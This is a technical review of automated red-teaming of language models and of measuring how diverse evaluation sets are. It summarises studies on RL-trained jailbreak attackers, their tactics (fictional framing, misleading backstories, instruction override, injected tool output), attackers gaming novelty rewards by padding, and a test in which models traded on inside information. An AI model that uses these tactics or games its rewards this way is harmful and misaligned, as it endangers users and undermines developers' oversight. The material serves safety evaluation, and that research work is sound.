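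Adding randomness does not solve this. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker against GPT-4.1 with and without an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of words unpredictable. They measured diversity as the mean cosine distance between eight attacks on the same objective. The bonus raised diversity from 0.30 to 0.34 and lowered the attack success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 percent. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that nearly all of those produced without the bonus presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, some mentioned documentaries or training courses instead. The higher diversity score mostly reflected these new settings, since every attack still placed the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional context.

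### From mazes to prompts

The idea of rewarding novelty directly comes from research on evolving simulated robots. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the task and selects whatever behaves least like its predecessors. In their best-known test, robots had to reach the exit of a maze with dead ends. The search tended to get stuck in a dead end when it selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, but it often reached the exit when it selected robots that finished far from where earlier ones had.

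In the maze, Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' finishing positions, so two robots that finished far apart must have moved differently. Prompts have no such natural measure of distance, so red-teamers use an encoder and compare embeddings. Two prompts can have distant embeddings while using the same trick.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* combines novelty with success. For a prompt x, which the attacker π writes in response to an instruction z and the target answers with y, training maximizes the average of

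An automated red-teamer can be trained to write prompts that maximize R(y) − β log [ π(x | z) / π_ref(x | z) ] − λ₀ log π(x | z) − λ₁ Σₙ SelfBLEU(x, n) − λ₂ Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), where z is the red-teamer's input, x is the prompt it writes, and y is the target model's response. The first term rewards prompts that elicit harmful responses, and the second penalizes the red-teamer for drifting from a reference model. The other three terms encourage variety. The λ₀ term rewards prompts the red-teamer was unlikely to produce, the λ₁ term penalizes n-gram overlap with earlier prompts, and the λ₂ term penalizes prompts whose embeddings φ(x) are similar to those of earlier prompts x′.

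R(y) is the grader's score for harm. The term with β keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model, π_ref, so that it does not produce gibberish, and the term with λ₀ is an entropy bonus. The last two terms are the novelty reward. SelfBLEU measures how much the prompt overlaps with earlier prompts in runs of n words, and the final term sums the cosine similarities between the embedding φ(x) and that of every earlier prompt x′.

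In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to a film review so that GPT-2, the target, would continue it with toxic text. The full reward produced about as many toxic continuations as plain reinforcement learning, with much more variety in wording and embeddings. Its attacks were also more varied than those from Casper and colleagues' reward, which uses the target's own embeddings. Against models that follow instructions, such as Dolly-7B, it also produced more successful attacks than the other methods. But the diversity scores for wording and embeddings closely resembled the reward's two novelty terms, so the higher scores mainly show that the attacker could increase what it was rewarded for.

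*DiveR-CT* shows that an attacker can increase the average distance it is rewarded for while reducing other kinds of variety. The method compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, much as novelty search did. When the researchers went back to averaging over the whole history, the mean distance between successful attacks rose from 0.391 to 0.411, the highest of all the versions they tried, but the Vendi score and both measures of varied wording fell.

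With its usual settings, *DiveR-CT* did better than the curiosity reward on all four diversity measures when their success rates were similar. At a success rate of about 87 percent, the normalised Vendi score was 0.110 for *DiveR-CT* and 0.076 for the curiosity reward, compared with 0.010 for plain reinforcement learning. The reward and the embedding-based scores were both computed with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so this comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one.

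### Separating what an attack asks for from how it asks

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem into two steps. A language model first generates many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for grading whether an attack achieved it. The attacker then learns to write varied attacks for each goal. They used attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo.

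For each goal, the attacker writes a sequence of attacks. Every attack after the first earns a reward for differing from its closest predecessor in the sequence. With the whole embedding, an attacker could earn this reward by drifting to another subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of the embedding that reflects the goal. They collected the embeddings of the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch, and found a set of directions Q that spans them. The projection onto those directions is

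P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ,

and the style embedding of an attack p is what remains after subtracting it:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P.

The novelty reward is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's style embedding and those of the earlier attacks.

Suppose two attacks both ask for a satirical newspaper column, but about different groups of people. Let their embeddings be 0.8g₁ + 0.6s and 0.8g₂ + 0.6s, where g₁ and g₂ represent the goals, s represents the style, and all three are orthogonal unit vectors. The cosine similarity of the whole embeddings is 0.36, so the attacks look quite different. After the projection removes g₁ and g₂, the similarity is 1, which correctly indicates that the attacks use the same tactic.

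Beutel and colleagues compared six ways of writing attacks meant to elicit unsafe answers. Both diversity scores are average cosine distances, and the encoder text-embedding-ada-002 supplied the embeddings for the reward:

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
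| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Generated goals, one attack per goal | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sequences, novelty from whole embeddings | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Sequences, novelty from style embeddings | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Attacks from plain reinforcement learning nearly always succeeded but had almost no variety. The style reward produced far more varied attacks, most of which still succeeded. Part of its lead in style diversity comes from using the same projection for the reward and the score. Success rates varied between the three training runs of each method, with a standard deviation of 0.13 for the style reward and 0.42 for the curiosity reward.

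The success rates overstate how often attacks achieved their assigned goals, because an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the answer, even if the answer had nothing to do with the goal. When the researchers graded answers against the goals, attackers that wrote one attack per goal succeeded 15 percent of the time, and those trained on sequences succeeded 3 percent of the time. The attackers had mostly learned to set off the classifier and ignore their instructions, so the attacks counted as successful largely lacked the variety of goals that the system was meant to guarantee.

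A second task avoided this problem because its only grader was the goal-specific question. The attacker hid instructions in material that the target would read, such as the output of a software tool. The style reward gave a success rate of 0.35 and a style diversity of 0.62, while rewarding novelty based on whole embeddings gave a success rate of 0.42 and a style diversity of 0.50. Overall diversity was 0.20 for both, so the whole-embedding score did not reflect the difference in style.

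Beutel and colleagues also read some of the attacks. They wrote that the attacks produced with the curiosity reward had "seemingly high diversity by our metrics" but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". This was an informal judgement, without blind ratings or a count of distinct tactics, but it concerns diversity, which the embeddings were supposed to measure.

### Why training finds errors that a metric rarely meets

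An attacker can change an attack's embedding without changing its tactic. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text to attacks. The style projection does not prevent this, because it removes what the attack has in common with the goals and treats everything else as style, including irrelevant sentences.

They responded with a length penalty, but it could cut an attack's reward by only about half, and the novelty term could change the reward by much more. That term compares an attack's novelty with the batch average and passes the result through a steep curve. An attack half a unit above the average on the normalised scale scores 0.92, and one half a unit below scores 0.08. Padding that moved an attack from the lower score to the higher one would multiply its reward by about 12, or by 6 after the full length penalty, so the penalty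 weakens the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it.

If one in 1,000 of an untrained attacker's prompts is an old attack that the encoder scores as new because of its wording, such false splits would barely change a coverage metric computed over the whole set.

Training can make false splits dominate the attacker's output. With a fixed reward R and the β penalty from the curiosity formula, the best policy multiplies each prompt's original probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward for a false split is 1 higher than for any other prompt and β is 0.1, its relative probability grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A 0.1 percent share of false splits would then rise to 96 percent. A real novelty reward falls as similar prompts accumulate, so the attacker would have to keep finding new ways to make similar prompts look different. But irrelevant text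 is plentiful, and adding it can move a prompt's embedding in many directions when the encoder has hundreds of dimensions.

The reward for success adds to the problem because old attacks already work. Suppose the total reward is success multiplied by novelty. A known attack with some padding might succeed 90 percent of the time and have a novelty of 0.5, for an average reward of 0.45. A new approach with a novelty of 0.9 might succeed only 10 percent of the time at first, for an average reward of 0.09. Training would favour the padded attack even though the encoder correctly scores it as less novel.

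The attacker earns almost no novelty reward for false merges, which are different attacks that the encoder places close together. Training therefore steers it away from them and toward false splits, which are similar attacks that the encoder places far apart. The resulting attacks can score as very diverse under that encoder yet leave out the near-identical wordings that would show where a model stops refusing.

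### Using a safety classifier as the encoder

One response is to choose an encoder that ignores superficial changes. In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted attacks on different harmful topics, such as fraud, violence and privacy. They used embeddings from LLaMA-Guard-3-1B because it is a language model trained to classify harmful conversations, a task that requires distinguishing such topics. They embedded each prompt together with the target model's answer.

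They first tested this encoder on existing attack prompts. Some sets used one template for many harmful topics, and others used many templates for one topic. Averaging the results for three sets of each kind gives these diversity scores:

| Prompts | LLaMA-Guard-3-1B | DuoGuard-1.5B | Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Ordinary sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.239 |
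| Many templates, one topic | 0.037 | 0.134 | 0.168 | 0.413 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.157 | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.556 |

The ordinary embeddings gave much higher scores to sets with one topic in many templates than to sets with many topics in one template. An attacker seeking novelty under these embeddings would therefore do better to change the template than the topic. LLaMA-Guard-3-1B gave higher scores to the sets with many topics. DuoGuard and Qwen3Guard, which are also safety classifiers, scored the two kinds of set almost the same, so training for safety classification does not by itself make an encoder suitable.

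Ding and colleagues also describe CALM, an earlier attacker rewarded for varied wording and varied sentence embeddings. Against GPT-4o, CALM scored higher than plain reinforcement learning for variety of wording (0.209 versus 0.146) but lower for variety of topic (0.011 versus 0.021), and it repeatedly wrote about assassins. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes the same general point that diverse embeddings do not necessarily mean diverse attack styles or risk categories.

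*RedTopic* scored 0.219 for wording and 0.139 for topic. Its reward combines harm and topic diversity through their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low unless both are high. With a harm score of 0.9 and a topic diversity of 0.05, the result is only 0.09. The reward also falls if variety of wording and sentence embeddings drops below a threshold, but variety above the threshold earns nothing extra, so the attacker has much less incentive to add padding.

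The topic score deliberately gives little credit for a new technique on an old topic, though a developer testing refusals would want to find such techniques. The validation also used existing prompts, and an attacker trained against the classifier's embeddings might discover false splits that were not in them. *RedTopic*'s high topic score cannot rule this out, because it was computed with the encoder used in *RedTopic*'s own reward.

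### A novelty term that sometimes broke training

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tested whether an attacker model could pursue goals it had not seen in training. They trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker on some goals and tested it on others, including several about computer security. Without a novelty term, training against Qwen3-8B as the target raised the attacker's average success rate on unseen goals from 21 to 38 percent.

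The researchers then added a reward for attacks whose embeddings, computed with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had low average cosine similarity to those of a reference set. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones. The successful attacks were also more diverse than those of the untrained model. The gain on unfamiliar goals is more informative than the gain in diversity, because separate detection programs that did not use the encoder measured success.

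In another configuration, the best one without the novelty term, adding the term made training collapse, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. Padmakumar and colleagues ran each configuration once and gave the two rewards equal weight, so better tuning might prevent the collapse. They also read attacks from the version trained with the novelty term and could not identify any new features.

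The reference set may help explain this. It contained attacks that the untrained Qwen3-8B had written, and it did not grow during training. The reward was therefore higher for attacks unlike the model's original ones, but an attacker could keep earning the same novelty reward by repeating one unusual prompt.

### How much variety do adaptive attackers lose?

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender together, so that each adapted to the other, and reported that the attacks became less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce this loss of variety using a criterion fixed in advance, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. Tava rewarded the attacker only for success, so the study measured the problem that a novelty reward is supposed to solve.

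Each of three runs had 12 rounds. In every round, the attacker trained twice, then the defender trained to refuse some of the successful attacks while still answering harmless requests. After each attacker update, Tava collected eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours and embedded them with bge-large-en-v1.5. The main measure, attack diversity retention, is

ADR = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(start),

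where d_b is the mean cosine distance between attacks for behaviour b, and the sums run over the behaviours with enough valid attacks for a comparison. An ADR of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as those of the untrained attacker.

By the final update, all three attackers had become much more successful against the original defender and much less varied:

| Measure after the last update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
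|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours for which the first attack succeeded (before training) | 73% (4%) | 58% (0%) | 81% (0%) |
| ADR | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average length, relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Pairs of attacks with a cosine above 0.95 (before training) | 21% (5%) | 19% (3%) | 13% (0%) |
| Successful training attacks that used a fictional or hypothetical setting | 79% | 63% | 32% |

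A new sample of attacks from the same attackers gave ADR values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37 to 39 percent. All three met Tava's criterion, which required the value and its confidence interval to be below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective.

The result depends considerably on when diversity is measured. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its initial value. It fell clearly below the threshold only late in training. A developer who checked after one or two updates could have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

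Length explains part of the loss. Even before training, longer attacks had embeddings closer together than shorter ones, and training made the attacks longer. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, about 30 percent. Longer text therefore does not automatically look more novel, and padding probably has to differ from one attack to the next to spread the embeddings apart.

The runs with similar ADR values had quite different mixtures of tactics. In Run 1, 79 percent of the successful attacks used a fictional or hypothetical setting. In Run 3, that share was 32 percent, while 30 percent used a misleading backstory, 19 percent asked for the content in another format, and 17 percent tried to override earlier instructions. An ADR of about 0.63 therefore did not distinguish an attacker that had settled on one tactic from one that was still using several. The tactic labels are approximate,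 because Tava used the same encoder to match each attack to the closest of seven descriptions, and no human checked them.

Tava ended training early, after seeing interim results, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The study also had no run with a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the two models together caused the loss or slowed it.

### Changing the target instead of measuring distance

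*Active Attacks*, a method from 2025, periodically trains the target model to resist the attacks found so far, so that they stop earning a reward and the attacker has to look for others. This tests novelty by the target's behaviour instead of by the distance between embeddings. A variation on an old attack earns a reward only if it gets past the retrained target, in which case it has exposed a remaining weakness, regardless of its embedding.

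The test depends on how well the target model learns. If it learns to refuse only the exact wordings it has seen, trivially disguised attacks will keep working. If it starts refusing everything, the search will stop before it has found all the original weaknesses, so training must also reward helpful answers to harmless requests, as it did in Bullwinkel and colleagues' system.

Tava's attackers also trained against a defender that was being retrained, but they still settled on a narrower range of tactics. The defender learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, and the attackers' median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4 percent in the first three updates to 40 percent in the last three. The defender apparently did not learn fast enough to stop the most common tactics from working, and retraining can push an attacker towards new tactics only if it does that.

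### Is a novelty reward better than none?

The best evidence for novelty rewards comes from tests that do not depend on the encoder. *DiveR-CT* fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to refuse attacks from different attackers, then tested it on three separate sets of harmful prompts. Training on attacks found with the curiosity reward made the model more resistant than training on attacks found with plain reinforcement learning, and training on *DiveR-CT*'s attacks made it more resistant still. If the extra diversity had consisted entirely of disguised versions of the same attacks, it probably would not have helped so much on other people's prompts. With a newer classifier, Llama Guard 2, as the grader, *DiveR-CT* also found attacks related to cybersecurity, while the two other methods did not.

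Those models are now old and small, but narrow attacks appear to be a problem in newer work too. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The defender then gave harmful answers to only 1.7 percent of the prompts in WildGuardTest, a general safety benchmark, but to 24 percent of a set of role-playing jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference, and propose rewarding new strategies as a possible remedy.

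A novelty reward can also make an attacker less effective. With standard settings, the curiosity reward's success rate dropped sharply against Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models, which resist attacks better than GPT-2. When success is rare, an attacker can get more reward by writing varied prompts that don't work. *DiveR-CT* avoids this by increasing the weight on success whenever the success score falls below a chosen level. Its attacks on these models remained more successful and more diverse than those trained with the curiosity reward.

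A developer can gain from a novelty reward even if the encoder is imperfect, as long as something else judges the result. A different encoder is a partial check, though it may wrongly treat the same attacks as different. A stronger check is to retrain the target on the attacks and test it on independent prompts, because attacks that differ only in their disguise should improve it little there. People can also sort a sample of successful attacks by tactic. Beutel et al. and Padmakumar et al. read some of their attacks but did not count the tactics, so their results do not show how much of the added diversity came from new attacks and how much from new wording.

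## Can an evaluation set score as diverse and still miss failures?

An evaluation set is a fixed list of questions that developers reuse to compare models. When building one, developers use embeddings to prune similar questions, check the variety of questions that a language model wrote, and map which topics the set covers. In each case the embeddings describe the questions, but whether the set exposes a failure depends on how models answer them. Two questions that look redundant can get different answers.

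### Pruning similar questions

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, wanted to make old benchmarks cheaper to run and harder to pass. Their method, SMART filtering, removes three kinds of multiple-choice question:

- Easy questions, which seven leading open models all answer correctly with a probability above 0.8. The filter keeps a random tenth of these.
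- Contaminated questions, for which all seven models pick the right answer with the same confidence when they see only the answer choices. This suggests that they met the question in training.
- Similar questions. The encoder SentenceBERT embeds each question with its answer choices. The filter then groups questions that are closer than a threshold and deletes a random half of each group.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Easy | Similar | Agreement between old and new rankings |
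|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 64.4% | 12.6% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 35.0% | 3.3% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 27.6% | 8.9% | 0.965 |

The benchmarks shrank by 48 percent on average, and the ranking of 29 models barely changed. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.845 for ARC but hardly changed for the other two benchmarks.

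This is good evidence that developers can rank models with far fewer questions. It is only weak evidence about the similarity step, because most of the deleted questions were easy. A stable ranking is also a lenient test, because one question in 8,000 changes a model's score by only about 0.01 percentage points. A benchmark could lose its only question about a dangerous behaviour without affecting the ranking. If one other question has a very similar embedding, the filter deletes the question about the dangerous behaviour half the time.

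Gupta and colleagues read a sample of 100 questions that the filter had removed as similar, and judged 93 similar, 5 borderline and 2 different. They did not report whether models answered the similar questions alike, which matters more for finding failures.

A preliminary step that removes whole subsets whose form differs from the rest could do more damage in a safety benchmark, where such a subset may be the only one that tests a particular risk. In MMLU, this step removed the questions about moral scenarios, partly because of doubts about whether a general benchmark should include them.

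### Checking questions that a model wrote

Language models can write thousands of evaluation questions in a few hours, too many for people to read. In 2024, researchers proposed embedding diversity entropy as a quick check on their variety. It starts by subtracting the average embedding from every question's embedding. The covariance matrix of the results has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d, one for each of d directions, which show how much the questions vary along each. With pᵢ as each eigenvalue's share of the total, the score is

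EDE = −(1 / log d) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Embedding diversity entropy is 1 if the questions vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary along only one. Its formula resembles the logarithm of the Vendi score, but unlike the Vendi score, it doesn't measure how widely the embeddings are spread. If every embedding moves to a tenth of its distance from the average, each direction's share of the variation stays the same, and so does the score. A set of near-copies can therefore score well.

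The number of questions also limits the score. A set of 180 questions has at most 179 eigenvalues above zero, so with a 1,024-dimension encoder it cannot score above log 179 / log 1024, or about 0.75. The researchers' sets had about 180 questions per category and mostly scored around 0.65, which may be closer to the maximum possible score than it looks. The researchers also measured volume, which uses the range of the embeddings in each dimension and so depends on a few extreme questions. They recommended treating both measures with caution.

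The researchers tested the scores on a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 to measure tendencies such as seeking power or wealth. People wrote about a third of its 24,500 questions and language models wrote the rest. When they had a newer model write replacements, embedding diversity entropy fell by an average of 1 percent, which could be noise.

The problem was much larger in the models' answers. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions in that category and to 88 percent of the model-written ones. Over all 16 categories, the average gap between the two sets was 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. A developer could have judged the same model safe or dangerous depending on which set of questions they used.

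A simple classifier using embeddings from the encoder E5 could tell human-written from model-written questions about power almost perfectly, so the embeddings did capture a difference between the two groups. But a diversity score would not have indicated a problem, because combining two dissimilar groups makes a set look more varied. The score also can't show which group measures the trait properly.

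The researchers also found that the answer key was reversed for the whole power-seeking category. If they computed the gap before correcting the key for one of the groups, much of the gap could be due to the labelling error, since reversing the key turns 88 percent into 12 percent. No diversity score could have revealed this error, because the embeddings covered the questions and the choices but not the key.

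### Mapping what benchmarks cover

Embeddings can also compare whole benchmarks. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, mapped prompts from five safety benchmarks: AEGIS 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each. The map took four steps:

1. The encoder MiniLM embedded every prompt.
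2. UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, flattened the embeddings into two dimensions.
3. K-means divided the map into six clusters.
4. GPT-4 read four prompts from each cluster and chose a label from the risk categories of AEGIS 2.0.

The labels included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. Bennion and colleagues checked the clusters with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), so it is near 1 for a prompt deep inside a well-separated cluster and near 0 for one on a border. The average score was 0.470, which indicates moderate separation. They had chosen the encoder and the flattening method to make this score high, so it partly reflects that tuning.

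The gaps they report are imbalances between benchmarks. Gretel's prompts focus on privacy and rarely concern suicide, while WildGuardMix emphasizes self-harm. A developer who used only Gretel's benchmark would learn little about how a model responds to someone in crisis. The map is therefore useful for choosing a second benchmark. But these two benchmarks have by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 for the other three, so some of the separation on the map may reflect length and style.

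### What a map of existing questions leaves out

This kind of gap is visible only when another benchmark covers it. If none of the five benchmarks contains a prompt about an AI agent that switches off its own monitoring, the map has no cluster for that topic and no sign that one is missing. Adding a few such prompts might not help, because k-means assigns every prompt to an existing cluster. GPT-4 also could have labelled a cluster "Other" but never did.

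Looking for empty regions doesn't solve the problem either. MiniLM's embeddings have 384 dimensions. Cutting each dimension in half creates 2³⁸⁴ cells, a number with 116 digits, so a few thousand prompts leave practically all of them empty. Some of these would hold recipes or weather reports, and most would hold no sensible text. A developer can't tell from the geometry which empty cells correspond to a danger.

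Existing benchmarks do leave much out. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already knew and understood the risks they test:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Predefined risks, with predefined triggers such as a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| New examples of a risk that people already anticipate | 33 |
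| Documented machine-learning problems that safety tests usually ignore | 5 |
| Behaviour that nobody anticipated | 2 |

The first group makes up 81 percent of the total. An embedding map of all 210 benchmarks would mostly show how people have divided up the dangers they already had in mind. Only 72 of the benchmarks include an explicit statement of their blind spots, which Yu and colleagues recommend as a first remedy.

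A map can also fail to show that languages are missing. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that 165 are only in English. A map of those 165 could look evenly filled although none of them test how a model behaves in Chinese or Swahili.

People can find some of these gaps by thinking about how a system works. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 agent benchmarks with a list of risks and reports that none tests whether safety instructions survive when an agent summarizes its earlier context to save space. Someone who knows that agents do this can see that an instruction might get lost, but no arrangement of the existing questions would suggest it.

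### How much can behaviour vary within one neighbourhood?

A diverse evaluation set can miss failures because it leaves out some topics. It can also cover every topic but not include the wording that triggers a failure. How often this happens depends on how much the model's behaviour varies among closely related prompts.

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and tested about 1,000 natural-sounding questions related to each. GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests. In a 2025 talk, Addepalli (2025), in *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, gave its attack success rate on the related questions as more than 90 percent. The paper's figure is 89 percent, and it counts a request as a success if at least one of its 1,000 related questions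 drew an unsafe answer. Stricter counts give very different results:

| What counts as success for a request | Related questions | Simple paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 1,000 works | 89% | 67% |
| At least 10 of 1,000 work | 68% | 38% |
| At least 100 of 1,000 work | 8% | 6% |
| Average number that work | 36 | 22 |

GPT-4o answered unsafely an average of 36 times in 1,000, or about 3.6 percent of the time, so a developer who tested one related question per request would expect about 4 failures among the 100. The results of 0, 4 and 89 percent all come from the same model and differ only because of how many neighbours the developer tests.

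The 89 percent figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, then even with a model that never failed, 63 percent of requests would have at least one flagged answer, but almost none would have ten. The finding that 68 percent of requests had at least ten successes is therefore stronger evidence that most requests had unsafe neighbours. The grader also judged each answer against the new question, so a success doesn't prove that the answer fulfilled the original request.

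GPT-4o is now an old model, and 1,000 is a large number of nearby questions to try for each request. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller and better-controlled test on five models. The test used 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Every model received the same texts, with randomness turned off.

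| Model | Unsafe on the original | Unsafe on at least one form | Expected if forms failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 58% |

Between 5 and 13 percent of requests were safe in the original form but unsafe in another. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because no request changed from safe to unsafe when Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording five times on two of the models. Changes in meaning explain little of it, because leaving out rewordings that altered the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's total only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent. On average, a single form exposed about half of the failures that all five exposed together.

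No form was the most dangerous for every model, so a developer can't keep only the worst one. Rewording also affected harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the safe prompts from XSTest, models refused between 6 and 18 percent of them after accepting the originals.

The last column of the table, calculated from the failure rates for each form, shows that the failures are far from random, since a request that fails in one form is more likely to fail in the others. Even so, testing only one wording of each request would miss failures that occur in other wordings. Coverage measures that give little credit for paraphrases, such as those of Wei and colleagues, would undervalue the rewordings that exposed many of these failures.

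The published wording of a test can be especially unrepresentative. One scenario from 2024 tests whether a model under pressure will trade on inside information. Researchers later wrote 200 variants with the same meaning and ran each 100 times. Llama 3.3 made the trade in more than 85 percent of runs with the published text, but in only about 1 percent with shorter variants. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in any version. The researchers suspect that some models had learned the published text in training. Another explanation is that the shorter variants left out some of the pressure, and some models also failed on variants close to the original length. Either way, a filter that kept only one version could make Llama 3.3 appear to fail usually or almost never, depending on which version it kept.

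### When does spreading tests out help?

The case for diversity comes from software testing. In adaptive random testing, testers assume that inputs that break a program are close together, so an input near one that passed will probably pass too. They therefore run whichever candidate is furthest from its nearest neighbour among the inputs already tested.

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried this on 46 prompt templates for tasks such as logic puzzles and classifying reviews, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They scored each testing order from 0 to 100 by how early it found the wrong answers, with random order scoring about 50. Their best version measured distance by file compression:

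NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length of a text and xy is the two texts joined together. Texts with much in common compress well together, so the distance between them is small. This version scored 7.24 percent higher than random order on average, a gain of between 3 and 4 points. On a task about following directions, the score rose from 48.3 to 82.6.

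Spreading tests out can therefore find failures sooner, but the result doesn't support using embeddings to do it. With distances from the encoder Sentence-BERT, the improvement over random order was not statistically significant. The embeddings helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The score rose from 50.1 to 66.6 for sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, but fell from 50.6 to 26.1 for counting objects in a list, where failures came much later than in random order. All 46 templates tested for wrong answers, not unsafe behaviour.

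A simple calculation shows when spreading out should work. Suppose a model is vulnerable in a neighbourhood of similar prompts and fails on a share q of them. Testing k of the prompts exposes the weakness with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ:

| Share of the neighbourhood that fails | 1 prompt tested | 5 tested | 20 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
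| 3.6%, GPT-4o's average in the related-question test | 4% | 17% | 52% |

Suppose a developer can run 100 tests and half of all neighbourhoods are vulnerable. If failures fill each vulnerable neighbourhood, one test in each of 100 neighbourhoods finds 50 vulnerable ones, while five tests in each of 20 finds only 10. If failures occupy only a tenth of each vulnerable neighbourhood, the two plans find about 5 and 4, so spreading the tests out helps much less.

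The greater danger is that people will misread the results. In the second case, one test per neighbourhood produces 95 passes, and 45 of them come from neighbourhoods with a weakness. The evaluation set would score as highly diverse, but anyone who took a pass to mean that a neighbourhood had no weakness would be wrong nearly half the time. If the filter has permanently deleted the other prompts, there is no way to discover this. The filter also breaks up contrast pairs, as it does in preference data.

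Spreading tests out can also find fewer failures than random testing when earlier results show where to look. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied prompts that fail only occasionally. They ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4,923 of the prompts produced no unsafe answer. In a separate run of 150 answers per prompt, 790 of those prompts failed at least once. The overall rate of unsafe answers was 7.5 percent in both runs, so the average did not reveal the extra failing prompts.

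They then ranked the 4,923 prompts by their average cosine similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed in the first run. The top tenth contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth. For Gemma 3n E4B, the ratio was 1.7. They excluded prompts with the same underlying intent from the comparison, so the similarity wasn't only due to rewordings of one request. A rule that always picks prompts unlike those already tested would tend to skip this top tenth.

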